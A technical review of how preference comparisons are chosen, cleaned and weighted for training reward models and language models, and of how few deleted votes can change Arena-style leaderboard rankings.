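Suppose a model predicts a probability $p$ of 0.5 for each of 1,000 comparisons. People are indifferent about 600 of them and would choose one response 90% of the time in the other 400. If the developer asks about 500 at random, around 300 of the questions will be about ties. These answers have some value because they help to show that the margins are near zero. But as the model learns, its predictions for the 400 comparisons move towards 0.9, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.09, while $p(1-p)$ for the ties stays at 0.25 however many answers the developer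 collects. If the developer chooses the next batch by highest $p(1-p)$, it will contain an even larger share of ties.

Expected information gain avoids this in principle, because it falls as the models' predictions for a pair converge on a tie. A version of D-optimality that counts past answers also helps, because another 0.25 units of information matter less in a direction where the developer already has 25 units than in one where there is only 1. Both methods depend on the model's uncertainty estimates being accurate.

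In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this on people's choices between summaries. They trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on 4,096 comparisons, each selected from 16 random candidates. Uncertainty sampling did not significantly outperform random selection. Gleave and Irving suspect that randomness in people's answers varied greatly between comparisons and often obscured what the model could still learn. Two methods based on an ensemble, which should have separated these two kinds of uncertainty, did no better. In another test, with labels from a known distribution, the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving think the ensemble's members were too similar because they started from the same language model.

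Avoiding all close comparisons isn't a good strategy either. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that a person's preferences can be identified exactly only from decisions arbitrarily close to the point where the person would switch options, although these are probably the hardest decisions to make. If annotators could declare a tie, the developer would at least know which close comparisons to stop asking about.

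### Swiss InfoGain

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament system used in chess, which pairs players with similar scores in each round. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items at random at first, then favours pairs with the highest $p(1-p)$, calculated from the current ratings. Despite its name, this is uncertainty sampling, because $p(1-p)$ doesn't account for how precisely the two ratings have been estimated.

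They tested it by simulation, without annotators or a language model. Each of 100 items had a true value drawn from a normal distribution, and the aim was to estimate values that correlated with the true ones. Two equal items tied a third of the time. The baselines included a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs, counts of wins, Elo ratings (the system used in chess), an ordinary Swiss tournament, and round robins in which every item met every other (4,950 comparisons).

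In the first test, the methods other than the round robins were limited to about 550 comparisons. The round robins reached a correlation of around 0.96, and Swiss InfoGain reportedly did better with a ninth of the data. A second test varied the limit from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and averaged results over 100 random seeds. The Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 random pairs to overtake Swiss InfoGain, which used just under 2,500 on average, about 86% fewer.

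The two accounts of the budget are inconsistent. If Swiss InfoGain also used about 2,500 comparisons in the first test, it had over four times as many as the Bradley–Terry baseline and about half as many as the round robins, not a ninth. The baseline may also have been weak at small budgets, because its published algorithm starts every score at zero and takes only 20 small gradient steps. A rough calculation suggests that with 550 comparisons, these steps would typically move the scores less than halfway to their best-fitting values.

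Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos state that their methods improve the dataset that a developer later uses to train a reward model, and don't replace the reward model or other forms of active learning. The tournament scores 100 specific items, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) explains that this requires a model of the items' features, because comparisons alone provide no information about a new item. A tournament also needs several rounds, so annotators can't receive all their questions at the start.

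### Does active selection beat random choice?

Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. They used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 comparisons per round from a pool of 20,000. D-optimality and a variant that counts past answers led to the most accurate rankings of new responses and the most stable results. Selecting smaller batches and retraining more often improved results further. However, existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work with human annotators.

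*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a larger scale. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble predicted their quality, and a selection rule picked two for an AI judge to label. The researchers then trained a reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO. The table gives the reward model's improvement over the starting model on RewardBench 2 and the language model's average improvement on four benchmarks.

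| Pair selected | RewardBench 2 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two responses likely to be best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one, no judge | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 on the other benchmarks as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and worse for the language model. Choosing pairs with large predicted gaps was better for both. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or a similar rule gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs, but reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

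The rule in the last row labels the larger Qwen model's response as chosen without asking anyone, and it produced the highest language-model score. For DPO, much of a pair's value may therefore come from the contrast between a good response and a poor one, as in the earlier experiments on clear pairs, rather than from the information in the label. The pipeline generates 30 responses per prompt, so it saves annotation but not computation.

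In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from active selection when the candidate responses all came from the model in training. Their active rule selected the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection gave higher win rates for all three models tested, including 85% against 66% for Qwen3-1.7B. With a strong open reward model as the judge, the differences were under five points. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection.

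The active rule did help prevent some training runs from collapsing. With one judge, Gemma 2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection and barely changed under active selection. Win rates did not reflect such failures. In one run, the model ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, on models of up to seven billion parameters. Responses from a single model also probably vary less than responses from 30 different models, so a selection rule would have less to choose from.

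The largest claimed gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They used several reward-model heads to guide the choice of responses while continually updating a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the model matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Active selection accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction in labels, because the researchers also updated the model continually and changed the training rule to stop performance from collapsing. A larger model simulated the human choices. The researchers extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction for a million labels.

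Of these tests on language-model rewards, only Gleave and Irving's used people's choices, and it found no gain. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that active selection can also expose biases in an AI judge that cancel out in the original mix of comparisons. Suppose a judge overstates the chance that people prefer the longer response by ten percentage points on factual questions and understates it by ten on creative ones. In an even mix, the average error is zero. If a selection rule takes 80% of its comparisons from the factual questions, the average error becomes six points in favour of the longer response. Checking the judge against people on a random sample would miss this, so the developer also needs human labels for some of the comparisons the rule selects.

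## What should be done with judgements once they have been scored?

Some judgements look doubtful even when a developer has chosen the comparisons carefully. For example, a judgement may have an influence score that marks it as harmful, or a reward model may score the rejected response 4 points higher than the preferred one. The developer has five main options for handling such judgements.

| Action | When it helps | What it loses | Error it can introduce |
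|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the judgement | The prompt or both responses are poor, so neither label would teach much | Any correct labels that the filter flagged | The remaining data agree too closely with the filter |
| Give it less weight | The score is informative but uncertain | Part of the information in correct labels | A badly calibrated score underweights whole groups of pairs |
| Flip the label | The great majority of flagged labels are wrong | The annotator's actual choice | Correct labels become wrong ones |
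| Ask another annotator | The label is about as likely to be wrong as right | Money and time | The second annotator makes mistakes or has different tastes |
| Keep it and use a tolerant loss | Errors are random and hard to locate | Some of what correct but surprising labels could teach, or precision | The assumed error rate is wrong, or the errors share a direction |

LossDiff-IRM and pruning by influence score both drop judgements, which is safer than flipping them when the filter is inaccurate. Suppose a filter flags 100 judgements and 60 of them are wrong. Dropping all 100 removes the 60 mistakes but loses 40 correct judgements. Flipping them corrects the 60 mistakes but creates 40 new ones. If 92 were wrong, flipping would create only 8 new mistakes.

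Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets and trained Llama 3 8B on each result with DPO. For five ways of flagging pairs, they tested both removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' responses. Removal gave a higher average score than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13 of 20, while flipping did so in only 3. The best method used six public reward models and flagged a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher.

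| Treatment of flagged pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Flipping the label can't fix a pair whose prompt is poor. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found many such prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no products given.

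The scores may overstate how well the voting method works, because the voters and the scoring model were all public reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on the leaderboard that supplied the voters shared a base model or had very similar training data. GPT-4o also favoured the cleaned data, rating the resulting model's response better or tied on 65–77% of 200 test prompts per dataset. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of pairs, but their results vary. They tested different shares with two methods, and removing 10% gave the highest average score in four of eight tests.

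A second opinion is most useful when the first label is in doubt. Suppose the second annotator is right 89% of the time. If the original label had a 50% chance of being right, replacing it with the second annotator's label raises that chance to 89%. But if the original had a 95% chance of being right and the second annotator disagrees, the original is still right with probability 70%. The developer would then need a third opinion before changing it. These figures assume that the second annotator hasn't seen the first label or the model's score.

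### Why a confidently contradicted label pulls so hard

Suppose 56 people compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. Fifty-five choose the correct answer and one clicks on the other by accident. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss determines how strongly each judgement pushes the margin up or down. At a margin of 4, each correct judgement pushes it up with a force of 0.018, or 0.99 in total, and the accidental click pushes it down with a force of 0.98. The one wrong label roughly cancels the 55 correct ones, so the best-fitting margin is about 4.

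The weighted Bradley–Terry loss reduces the pull of doubtful judgements:

$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the reward margin of judgement $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Giving the accidental click a weight of 0.1 raises the best-fitting margin to 6.3. A weight of zero is the same as dropping the judgement.

If the developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones, they can change the loss for every judgement. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary loss and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that flip at random. Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as if a share $\varepsilon$ of it belonged to the other response:

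$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Smoothing reduces the influence of a contradicted label, but it also adds to the bias that label noise causes. In the earlier example, where random flips shrank a margin of 2 to about 1, smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would shrink it further, to about 0.6.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias by subtracting the second term. Their correction works for DPO and for reward models:

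$$\ell_{\text{corr}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a true margin of 4, the loss on a clean label is 0.018. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected loss is −1.315 if the recorded label is right and 5.352 if it is flipped. The average is $0.8 \times (-1.315) + 0.2 \times 5.352 = 0.018$, the same as the loss on a clean label.

The correction is right only on average. A flipped label at a margin of −4 produces a gradient of magnitude 1.32, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary loss, and the correct labels have to outweigh it. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, training therefore needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as it would with clean labels, or 2.8 times as much at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. The corrected loss also keeps falling as the margin grows on a label the model agrees with, so the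 model can become overconfident.

In a test with movie reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of 10,000 labels and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews. The reviews' average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the correction, which matched training on clean labels. But the label errors were simulated, so they fit the assumption of random flips exactly.

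Real annotators' errors may share a direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which such errors raise the chance that people choose a response from 0.50 to 0.53. It argues that the reward model absorbs this shift and that further training can make it more visible. The best-fitting reward margin rises only from 0 to 0.12, but at DPO's optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, a language model that started out equally likely to give either response would give the favoured one 77% of the time. Assuming a uniform flip rate can't fix this, because random flips move probabilities towards 0.5.

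### A loss that ignores extreme labels

Statisticians call a method redescending if the influence of a data point shrinks to zero as the point becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies this idea to flipped preference labels, requiring a flipped label's influence on the trained parameters to shrink to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong.

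Their proof that earlier losses fail starts from the influence formula. The Hessian depends only on the clean data, so a loss can succeed only if the gradient of the flipped pairs vanishes. DPO weights the gradient by $1-\sigma(m)$, which approaches 1 as the margin $m$ falls. Smoothing lowers this limit to $1-\varepsilon$, and the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues raises it to $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Dr. DPO, another robust variant, also has a nonzero limit, and IPO's gradient has no upper bound.

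Hölder-DPO replaces the measure of distance that DPO implicitly minimises with one that is less sensitive to outliers. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the loss on a pair is

$$\ell_\gamma = -(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p^{1+\gamma}$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method discounts unlikely labels. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a pull of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^\gamma(1-p)^2$, which goes to zero as $p$ does. The table shows the pull towards the recorded choice at five margins, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the value Fujisawa and colleagues recommend. A negative number means the loss pulls away from the recorded choice.

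| Loss | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| Corrected | 1.32 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.002 |

The fourth row is the loss $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$, which has the same form as Crowd-BT's likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues derive this loss and then set it aside. Its pull also falls to zero at extreme margins, so Fujisawa and colleagues' claim in their abstract that no existing alignment method is redescending looks too broad, although their proof holds for the five losses it covers.

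At the start of training, every margin is zero and every label has equal influence on the model. As the model learns the patterns that most labels share, the margins of most pairs rise. The margins of labels that contradict those patterns fall, and so does the influence of those labels. This happens even when such a label is correct, so the model may never learn from it.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong. If flipped labels no longer affect training, the model in effect fits only the clean share of the data. They multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable factor, and the best-fitting factor estimates that clean share. Their formula simplifies to

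$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}(p)\,\operatorname{avg}(p^\gamma)}{\operatorname{avg}(p^{1+\gamma})}$$

where each average runs over the whole dataset. Suppose the model gives 80 recorded choices a probability of 0.9 and 20 flipped ones a probability of 0.1. With $\gamma = 2$, the estimate is 17.6%, and it approaches 20% as the probability of the flipped labels approaches zero. The method then flags that share of the data, starting with the lowest probabilities. It needs no clean validation set and no gradients for individual pairs.

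The estimate assumes that correct labels get high probabilities and flipped ones get probabilities near zero. This assumption fails for close comparisons. If the model gives half the labels a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.6, the formula gives 9% noise even when every label is right. Differences in taste are a bigger problem. For the necklace question, where 70 people prefer the brief answer and 30 the detailed one, the loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest when the model gives the brief answer a probability of 1. The formula then gives 30% noise, and the method flags all 30 minority judgements.

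In the movie-review test, the estimates were accurate up to 20% noise and too low beyond that. With 40% of labels flipped, the method flagged 24% of the pairs. Of these, 93% were flipped, so it found 55% of the errors. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 increased the share of errors found to 86%, but precision fell to 83%. Detection was almost perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 responses replace the poor ones. This is an easier test, since the model may only have to learn to recognise GPT-4's style.

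Fujisawa and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Hölder-DPO reached a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 60.6% for Dr. DPO, 58.0% for ordinary DPO and 57.4% for the corrected loss. The methods ranked in the same order with a 12-billion-parameter model.

They then applied the method to the original HH-RLHF, with no planted errors, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Many of the flagged pairs had harmful prompts that a model should refuse, but both responses provided information. The label on such a pair may not be a mistake, so the 25% is better read as a share of unhelpful pairs. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, for every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. Removing the same number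 of pairs at random would show how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

Liu and colleagues (not the team that studied attention checks) cleaned data on a much larger scale to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

People worked only on the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. They fully verified fewer than 500,000 of these. Annotators could consult search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. In each round, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. For each pair that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar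 human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without further human work. If the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage matched a pair's label, the pair needed no new annotation. Otherwise, language models annotated it again. As a second check, the team used a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified data.

The team tested the effects of quality and quantity on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs in the second stage did not improve on the reward model they had started with, while adding cleaned pairs kept improving performance. About 290,000 cleaned pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The next table gives average benchmark accuracy during the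 first stage.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with flipped labels | 73.0% | 83.0% |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with flipped labels | 70.5% | 74.5% |

Flipping worked well here, unlike in Yeh and Li's experiments, but only with human guidance. An audit by Liu and colleagues suggests that the guidance made the flips more accurate. People who checked samples of flipped pairs from the second stage agreed with 92% of the flips. When two of the team's earlier reward models were used as filters in the same way, people agreed with only 57% and 61% of the flips, so about four in ten would have created errors.

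The quality of the human work also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average accuracy from 71.0% to 71.4%. Giving annotators machine-written notes on what to look for raised it to 72.1%, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2%. Each group of annotations covered different pairs, and accuracy differed by up to 0.6 points between the subsets before annotation, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. A developer who pays for second opinions may gain little if the new annotators have no more time or information than the old ones.

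### When a reward model filters its successor's data

Both stages of the Skywork project use a reward model to choose training data for the next reward model. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) describes the basic loop. The developer trains a reward model on human judgements, uses it to label new pairs, keeps the labels the model is confident about, and trains again on the larger set.

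Such a loop can strengthen a small bias. Suppose 100 annotators compare two equally good responses and 60 choose the longer one. A reward model trained on their judgements gives the longer response a probability of 0.6. The developer drops the 20 judgements that the model finds least likely, all of which favour the shorter response. Of the remaining 80 judgements, 75% favour the longer response. The developer trains a second model on these and again drops the least likely fifth, which leaves 64 judgements, 60 of which (94%) favour the longer response. If the developer filters the validation set in the same way, the model's measured accuracy rises from 60% to 94%, although people's preferences haven't changed.

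In machine learning, confirmation bias means that a model overfits to its own wrong labels. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), a general study of learning from few labels, found that after the first 25 iterations, training could do little to correct wrong machine labels. The problem was worse when there were fewer human labels.

One safeguard is to keep human judgements separate from the loop. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, calibrates confidence using only human-labelled comparisons. It also restarts the reward model from random weights in every round, so errors can carry over through the machine labels but not through the parameters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in reward models to their training data and proposes adding artificial pairs that penalise the biased choice. This requires the developer to know which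 bias to look for.

The evidence is strongest for fresh human audits. Liu and colleagues audited pairs that the filter kept as well as those it flipped, and people disagreed with 14% of the kept labels. An audit of only the flipped pairs would have missed these disagreements. Human guidance also improved the loop, as the gap between 83.0% and 74.5% in the table above shows, but the test removed all guidance at once and did not track any particular bias.

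Liu and colleagues' best model agreed with human choices on 81.2% of held-out comparisons, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Holding out annotators as well as comparisons would be a stricter test. If the same people label the training and test data, or follow the same machine-written notes, the reward model can score well by learning their habits.

Random retention would expose drift more directly. The developer would exempt a small random sample of pairs from all filtering and have new annotators judge them. In the length example, these annotators would still prefer the longer response 60% of the time after the filtered data had reached 94%. About 2,400 judgements would be enough to estimate this rate to within two percentage points. The method seems to be untested on preference data.

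### Do more accurate reward models produce better language models?

Cleaning that improves a reward model's accuracy is only useful if the language model improves too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy with the performance of the language models they were used with. It measured accuracy on 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Accuracy predicted performance well when the reward model picked the best of several finished responses, but less reliably when it was used for reinforcement learning. If the reward model and the language model came from different model families, the trained language model could be much worse even when the reward model had a high benchmark score.

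How accuracy is measured also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained models' performance on one dataset, while a stricter score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95. But all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark predicts results better than others do. Each of these papers proposed the measure that it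 found to be the better predictor, so independent tests would be useful.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between the scores of a language model's responses, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a language model slowly if its scores barely differ. In the paper's experiments, the most accurate reward model wasn't always the most effective. Training with the reward model whose scores varied most produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to improve as much.

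The Skywork results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues used four reward models to train two language models and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 69.1% | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 27B | 71.2% | 34.4 | 49.0 |
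| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | 77.8% | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 85.8% | 40.9 | 52.3 |

More accurate reward models gave better language models in every case, but four reward models are too few to establish a general rule. The two Llama-based reward models are the same size, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from the data. However, the newer one had far more data as well as cleaner data.

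Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on the same data and changed only the loss. With 40% of the movie-review labels flipped, reinforcement learning produced reviews with an average score of 0.78 when the reward model used the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction. Clean labels gave 0.99. Here, better treatment of noisy judgements also improved the language model, though on a task where a classifier defines the right answer.

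## Which votes decide a model leaderboard, and which make it more accurate?

A developer can test a cleaned training set by checking whether the resulting model improves, but a leaderboard's operator has no equivalent test because nobody knows the right order of the models. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520.

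On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Carbon led Argon by 7 points, so people should choose Carbon's response over Argon's about 51% of the time. Carbon's 34-point lead over the fifteenth model corresponded to about 55%.

### From votes to ranks

Arena calculates the scores by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In Chatbot Arena's version, a tie counted as half a win for each model. LMArena later released its ranking code as a software package called Arena-Rank. The package also reweights the data so that models with few battles (Arena's word for comparisons) are treated fairly, and it calculates a confidence interval for each score.

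Since November 2025, Arena has shown a rank spread next to each model's rank. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena considers two models tied if their spreads overlap.

A model's rank spread, the range of ranks it could plausibly hold, can be very wide. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) page listed a Baidu model in first place with 1,503 points after only 179 votes. The margin of error was 47 points, so the model's interval ran from 1,456 to 1,550. No other model's interval lay entirely above that range, but 37 reached above 1,456, which gave the Baidu model a rank spread of 1 to 38.

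### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the leader. Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places in their set of 57,477 historical votes from Chatbot Arena. Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the two models.

There are 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from this dataset, so refitting the model for each one is impractical. The researchers use influence scores to find promising votes instead:

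1. Start with the two models that are closest in score on either side of the cut-off. For first place, these are the leader and the runner-up.
2. Estimate how much deleting each vote would narrow the gap between them.
3. Delete the votes with the largest estimated effect, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. Refit the Bradley–Terry model without those votes and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, try the next-closest pair.

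For models A and B with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the estimate in step 2 is

$$\text{change in } (s_A - s_B) \approx -(e_A - e_B)^\top H^{-1} x_n\,(y_n - p_n)$$

The vector $x_n$ has a 1 for the first model in battle $n$, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The outcome $y_n$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, $p_n$ is its predicted chance of winning, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss. Multiplying by $e_A - e_B$ picks out the gap between A and B. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, which looks like a misprint.)

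The refit in step 4 rules out false alarms, but the method can miss votes that matter only in combination, so an even smaller set might sometimes be enough. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

The researchers applied the method to several other leaderboards and to two sports:

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes or games | Deletions that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
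| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web applications) | people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
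| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Lower places were often just as easy to change. In the human Chatbot Arena votes, deleting one vote changed which models were in the top ten, and deleting three changed the top five. Rankings based on human judgements were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on AI judgements.

In both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 surprisingly lost to a much weaker model. In one, a user asked how to write Python classes that people could install with a standard tool, and preferred a short answer from Vicuna-13B that ended abruptly. In the other, a computer science student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. The student preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's general ideas, such as chatbots and image recognition, to GPT-4's list of compilers, memory allocators and physics engines.

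The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 originally ranked first. Its appendix lists GPT-4-0125-preview as the loser of both battles. Deleting a model's losses can only raise its score, so this version must have started in second place.

These losses had so much influence because, as in a reward model, a result has more effect when it contradicts the prediction. A battle between the leader and the runner-up can still have as much influence, because it raises one score and lowers the other.

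### Does fragility mean that the votes are bad?

Suppose 10,000 people compare models A and B, and 5,010 choose A. Deleting 21 of A's votes leaves A with 4,989 votes to B's 4,990 and puts B first. The formula above gives the same answer. A's lead in score is $\ln(5010/4990) = 0.0040$, and each vote for A contributes about 0.0002, so it takes just over 20 deletions to remove the lead.

The difference between the two vote counts has a standard error of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ votes, so A's lead of 20 votes is 0.2 standard errors. If people liked the models equally, one would lead by at least 20 votes about 85% of the time.

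Suppose A beats B by 5,010 votes to 4,990. Deleting 21 of A's votes would put B ahead, which shows that the result is close but not whether the voters were careless. All 10,000 people could have read both responses carefully. The same count would be expected if 9,900 people had clicked at random, giving A about 4,950 votes, and the other 100 had preferred A by 60 to 40.

More generally, in a contest between two models with $n$ votes, deleting about $z/\sqrt{n}$ of the votes can erase a lead of $z$ standard errors. Reversing a lead of two standard errors therefore requires deleting about 2% of 10,000 votes, but only 0.2% of a million. The larger dataset looks ten times as fragile, although the statistical evidence for the leader is equally strong.

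The Chatbot Arena result looks like a near tie. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials, compared with all 100 on every other dataset. Deleting 1% of votes at random typically shifts a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a 23% chance of reversal implies that the lead was only about 0.07 standard errors, even smaller than in the example with 10,000 votes.

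Removing close competitors also made first place more secure. Changing the leader took 38 deletions when the runner-up's battles were excluded, and 63 when the battles of the second- to fifth-place models were excluded.

A ranking can be fragile even when every outcome is recorded correctly. In the NBA, where scores rather than votes decide who won, deleting 17 game results was enough to change the top-ranked team.

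Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But the version with AI judges also withstood the deletion of 1% of its data, so expert annotators can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, so each appears in about a third of the votes. On a larger leaderboard, most votes don't involve the top two models, so the votes that must be deleted to swap those two are a smaller share of the total.

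The deletion test is useful even alongside confidence intervals, which usually assume that votes are independent. In practice, one person may vote many times, or many users may submit similar prompts. Suppose A leads B by 200 votes out of 10,000, or two standard errors, but 300 of A's votes came from one account. Deleting that account's votes would put B ahead. The test can find such cases if the operator checks whether the decisive votes share a source.

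### Votes that move a ranking and votes that improve it

A vote affects the ranking if deleting it changes the models' order. It improves the ranking if including it brings the order closer to some target, such as the order that a much larger random sample of voters would produce. Researchers can identify the votes that affect the ranking from the votes alone, but they need evidence about the target to identify those that improve it.

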